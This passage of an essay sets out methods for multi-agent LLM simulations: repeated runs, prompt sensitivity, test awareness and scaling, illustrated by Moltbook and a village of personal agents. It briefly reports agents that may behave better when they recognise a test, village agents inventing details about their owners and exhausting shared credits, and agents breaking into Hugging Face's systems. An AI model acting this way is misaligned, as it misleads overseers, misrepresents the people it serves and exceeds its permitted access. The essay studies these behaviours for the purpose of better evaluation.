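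Minimal control still matters, because a prompt can encourage the very behaviour under study, as the prompts in Emergence World did.

It also matters whether agents know they are being tested, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work. The 65.2% figure doesn't measure this directly, because the models were asked about the study's purpose, which an agent busy with bookings might never consider. The balance experiment is stronger evidence, since its agents brought up the theory themselves and behaved differently when the clues were removed.

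An operator can make a test harder to recognise by using a copy of the real software and requests from past logs, and can then search the agents' private reasoning for remarks about being tested. The operator can also tell half of the simulated populations that they are in a test. If the two halves behave differently, agents in real use may also behave differently from agents in the simulation. If they behave the same, that is only mildly reassuring, because the populations that weren't told may have guessed.

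### Why repeated runs matter

In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the naming game with 24 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents choosing between two letters. They ran the same version 20 times, with only chance differing between runs. Seven populations settled on M and 13 on Q.

If the true chance of settling on M is 35%, two single runs will end on different letters with probability 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 46%. A researcher who ran the game once, added a rule that had no effect, and ran it again would therefore see an apparent effect almost half the time. Even after 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for M's share is 18% to 57%, so the result is compatible with an even chance.

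Adding agents to a simulation doesn't replace running it more times, because agents in one population influence one another. A run with 1,000 agents is still only one observation of how such a population turns out. This matters most for rare failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate still plausible after n runs without a failure.

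| Runs, all without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| **1** | 95% |
| **5** | 45% |
| **10** | 26% |
| **20** | 14% |
| **60** | 5% |

If the clinic's simulated calendar survived ten runs, the real one might still collapse one time in four.

Too few runs can also hide a real effect. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compares three ways of governing agents, with five runs of each. On all four ethical measures, every run under the strictest rules scored higher than every run without rules. Ten results can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and two of those separate the groups perfectly, so chance would produce this separation on a given measure 0.8% of the time. But the researchers made 15 comparisons, and the usual correction multiplies that figure by 15, giving 12%, which is above the conventional limit of 5%. With five runs per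 group, even the largest effect would have failed this test. I still think the consistent ranking is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more runs.

Results from single agents also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the system. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick the most likely next token.

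### Small changes in the setup

Repeating a run can't reveal a problem that every run shares, such as an unusual wording in the prompt. Downes and colleagues therefore tried seven variations of their naming game. Six, including a different layout for the agents' memories, made no detectable difference. The original prompt had asked the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer, and the seventh variation addressed it as a player instead. All 20 populations then settled on M, in about five rounds instead of 16.

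In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Changing only the format of the agents' character descriptions in the prompt lowered cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. When the agent played against simple fixed strategies, the same change shifted cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Interaction between agents also magnified the effect of the format for Claude and Gemini models but reduced it for a DeepSeek model. An operator who tests a new wording on one agent may therefore badly underestimate its effect on a population.

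Other researchers can check for such effects only if they know exactly what the original program did. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations, and none fully specified its main call to the model. Researchers also need to report technical failures. The software behind *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) stops a run when too many model calls fail, so that researchers don't mistake a broken server for a population of peaceful, inactive agents.

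### Simulating millions of agents

Repeated runs become expensive as populations grow. AgentTorch, an open-source simulation framework, reduces the cost by asking a language model about types of agents instead of each individual. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, used it to simulate 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic:

1. The program sorts people into types according to the traits mentioned in the prompt, such as age, gender and income.
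2. It asks GPT-3.5 several times whether a person of each type would go to work, given recent case numbers and any government payment. Two "yes" answers out of three give a probability of 67%.
3. Each person of that type goes to work or stays at home by a random draw with that probability.
4. The program calculates infections and unemployment, which then affect the next round of prompts.

One weekly decision by the whole city took about 400 calls to the model. The study also compared three forecasting methods, allowing the two that used a language model 300 calls per step.

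| Method | People simulated | Error, unemployment | Error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Types** | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| **Fixed rules, no language model** | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| **One call per person** | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The types did best, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate than individual agents at the same scale, because simulating 8.4 million people with separate calls was infeasible. The table mainly shows that 300 people are too few to represent a city in an epidemic. In a separate test, simulated work attendance tracked the real figures in only three of New York's five boroughs.

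People of the same type lose their individual histories and can't persuade or copy one another directly. Suppose each of 1,000 booking agents of one type has a 30% chance of hoarding a slot. If each choice is simulated independently, nearly every run will have between 270 and 330 hoarders. Among real agents that imitate one another, almost none or almost all 1,000 might hoard. Types work best when individuals respond separately to the same news, so they are a poor choice for studying conformity, collusion or private languages. The lookup table used for the naming game is a similar shortcut, but it keeps each agent's memory.

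### Moltbook: many agents, little teamwork

Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, lets researchers observe a large population that nobody designed as an experiment. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) studied an archive of 90,704 agents active there during three weeks in early 2026. They searched 60,045 technical discussions for collaboration, counting those that had at least three agents, five comments and one technical term and lasted at least half an hour. Only 164 discussions (0.3%) met these criteria.

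Yee and Koh gave each group discussion a quality score from 0 to 1. The presence of code counted for 0.3, comment quality for 0.3, the presence of tests for 0.2 and valid syntax for 0.2. Only 11 discussions, or 6.7%, reached the 0.5 needed to count as a success. On average, the group discussions scored well below similar threads with a single agent.

Yee and Koh acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair because groups may have formed around harder problems. A discussion without code also can't score above 0.3, so agents who solved a design problem in plain English would count as having failed. The rarity of group work is better evidence than its apparent failure rate, though it too depends on how group work is defined.

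*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also found that Moltbook's agents interacted a great deal but had little lasting influence on one another. Other researchers have reported token economies, religion-like movements and written manifestos there, according to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026). Both could be true, since agents can write manifestos without influencing one another. De Marzo and colleagues also note debate about how much people are involved in what the agents post.

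*The Crowd in the Machine* contrasts Moltbook with another 2026 incident, in which agents with a difficult task and a real stake coordinated to reach milestones that none could have reached alone. The comparison suggests that pressure affects whether agents coordinate, although other agents with every reason to cooperate have still failed to combine what they knew. The clinic shouldn't assume that agents who ignore one another on a quiet day will still do so when appointments run short.

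### The Agent Village: agents with human owners

In June 2026, residents of a temporary community in California spent four weeks with personal agents that recommended events, answered questions and looked for people they might like to meet. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports on the 239 agents. (The similarly named AI Village is a separate project, in which 27 agents pursue shared goals. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes it as a field site and not a controlled experiment.)

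The matching system identified 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 to residents. Both people accepted and began chatting in 147 cases, about a quarter of those suggested. Successful negotiations between agents took a median of 4.9 seconds, but the median time from finding a match to both people agreeing was 20 hours.

Agents also wrote 469 posts on a forum built by a resident, where they worked together on a charter. But forum activity could be misleading. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) describes an apparent exchange between two agents that was actually one account using two names. In another project, 82 AI personas divided $10,000 among proposals from the community. Their owners had helped write the personas' values but never confirmed the final allocation, so the allocation shows the personas' estimates of what their owners wanted.

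Some agents invented details about their owners, which is especially harmful when an agent introduces someone to strangers. The agents also used up their shared computing credits. Even good suggestions could be a burden. After one talk, four or five people messaged the same resident to arrange a meeting. A simulation could easily miss this, because simulated owners don't get tired of meeting people unless someone programs them to.

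The village had real stakes but no control group. Edge Esmeralda (2026), the event that hosted the village, had predicted that people with active agents would make more new contacts than people with dormant ones. Cosmos Institute reports no such comparison, so some of the 147 pairs might have met anyway. The residents had also chosen to attend an event about technology and social experiments, so they were probably more patient with a faulty agent than the clinic's patients would be.

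### The case for simulating anyway

Nobody can rerun that June with one rule changed, but in a simulation researchers can remove a sentence, keep everything else the same and repeat the comparison as often as their resources allow. *The PIMMUR Principles* used this method to find what was wrong with the earlier experiments. A position paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, summarised by Huxiu, argues for piloting policies in simulation before trying them on people. The clinic could use such a pilot to reject a bad booking rule without making any patients wait.

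Simulations can also be cheap enough for one person to run. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats gave a small group of GPT-5.6 agents some shared files and a common pool of tokens. The agents soon noticed one another, and they also reproduced the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses a shared resource. The experiment didn't predict anything, since it was run after agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face, but it gave snats a small system for studying similar behaviour.

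Some failures seen in simulations have later appeared in real use. In GovSim, a fishing simulation from 2024, most models exhausted the resource they shared. Two years later, the village's agents exhausted their credits. This doesn't prove that simulations can forecast when or how often a failure will happen, and a simple budget calculation might have revealed the same risk. Still, an operator who had taken GovSim seriously would have set a limit for each agent.

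The amount of evidence an operator needs depends on the claim. One realistic run can show that a failure is possible, but showing that a particular rule prevents it takes repeated runs with and without the rule, preferably with several models and wordings. Before relying on that rule, the clinic also needs a small trial with real patients and a way to undo mistakes.

### A checklist for any multi-agent experiment

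1. **Instructions:** Does the prompt ask for the behaviour that the researchers report? If so, look for a run without that sentence.
2. **Awareness:** Can the model tell what the test is for, and do the agents mention it in their reasoning?
3. **Repeats:** How many times did the whole population run? Count populations, not agents or messages.
4. **Robustness:** Does the result survive a different wording, prompt format and model?
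5. **Scale:** Did each agent make its own decisions and respond to the others, or did a few types stand in for everyone?
6. **Measurement:** Could a good outcome get a bad score, or the reverse? Read some cases, and look at the spread as well as the average. *Bias Cascade* (2026) warns that a simulation can match the average person while hiding minority opinions, or reach the right result by the wrong mechanism.
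7. **Similarity:** Do the tools, incentives, time pressure and information match those in real use, including the limits on people's time?
8. **Outside evidence:** Has anyone compared the result with logs from a real population or a small live trial?
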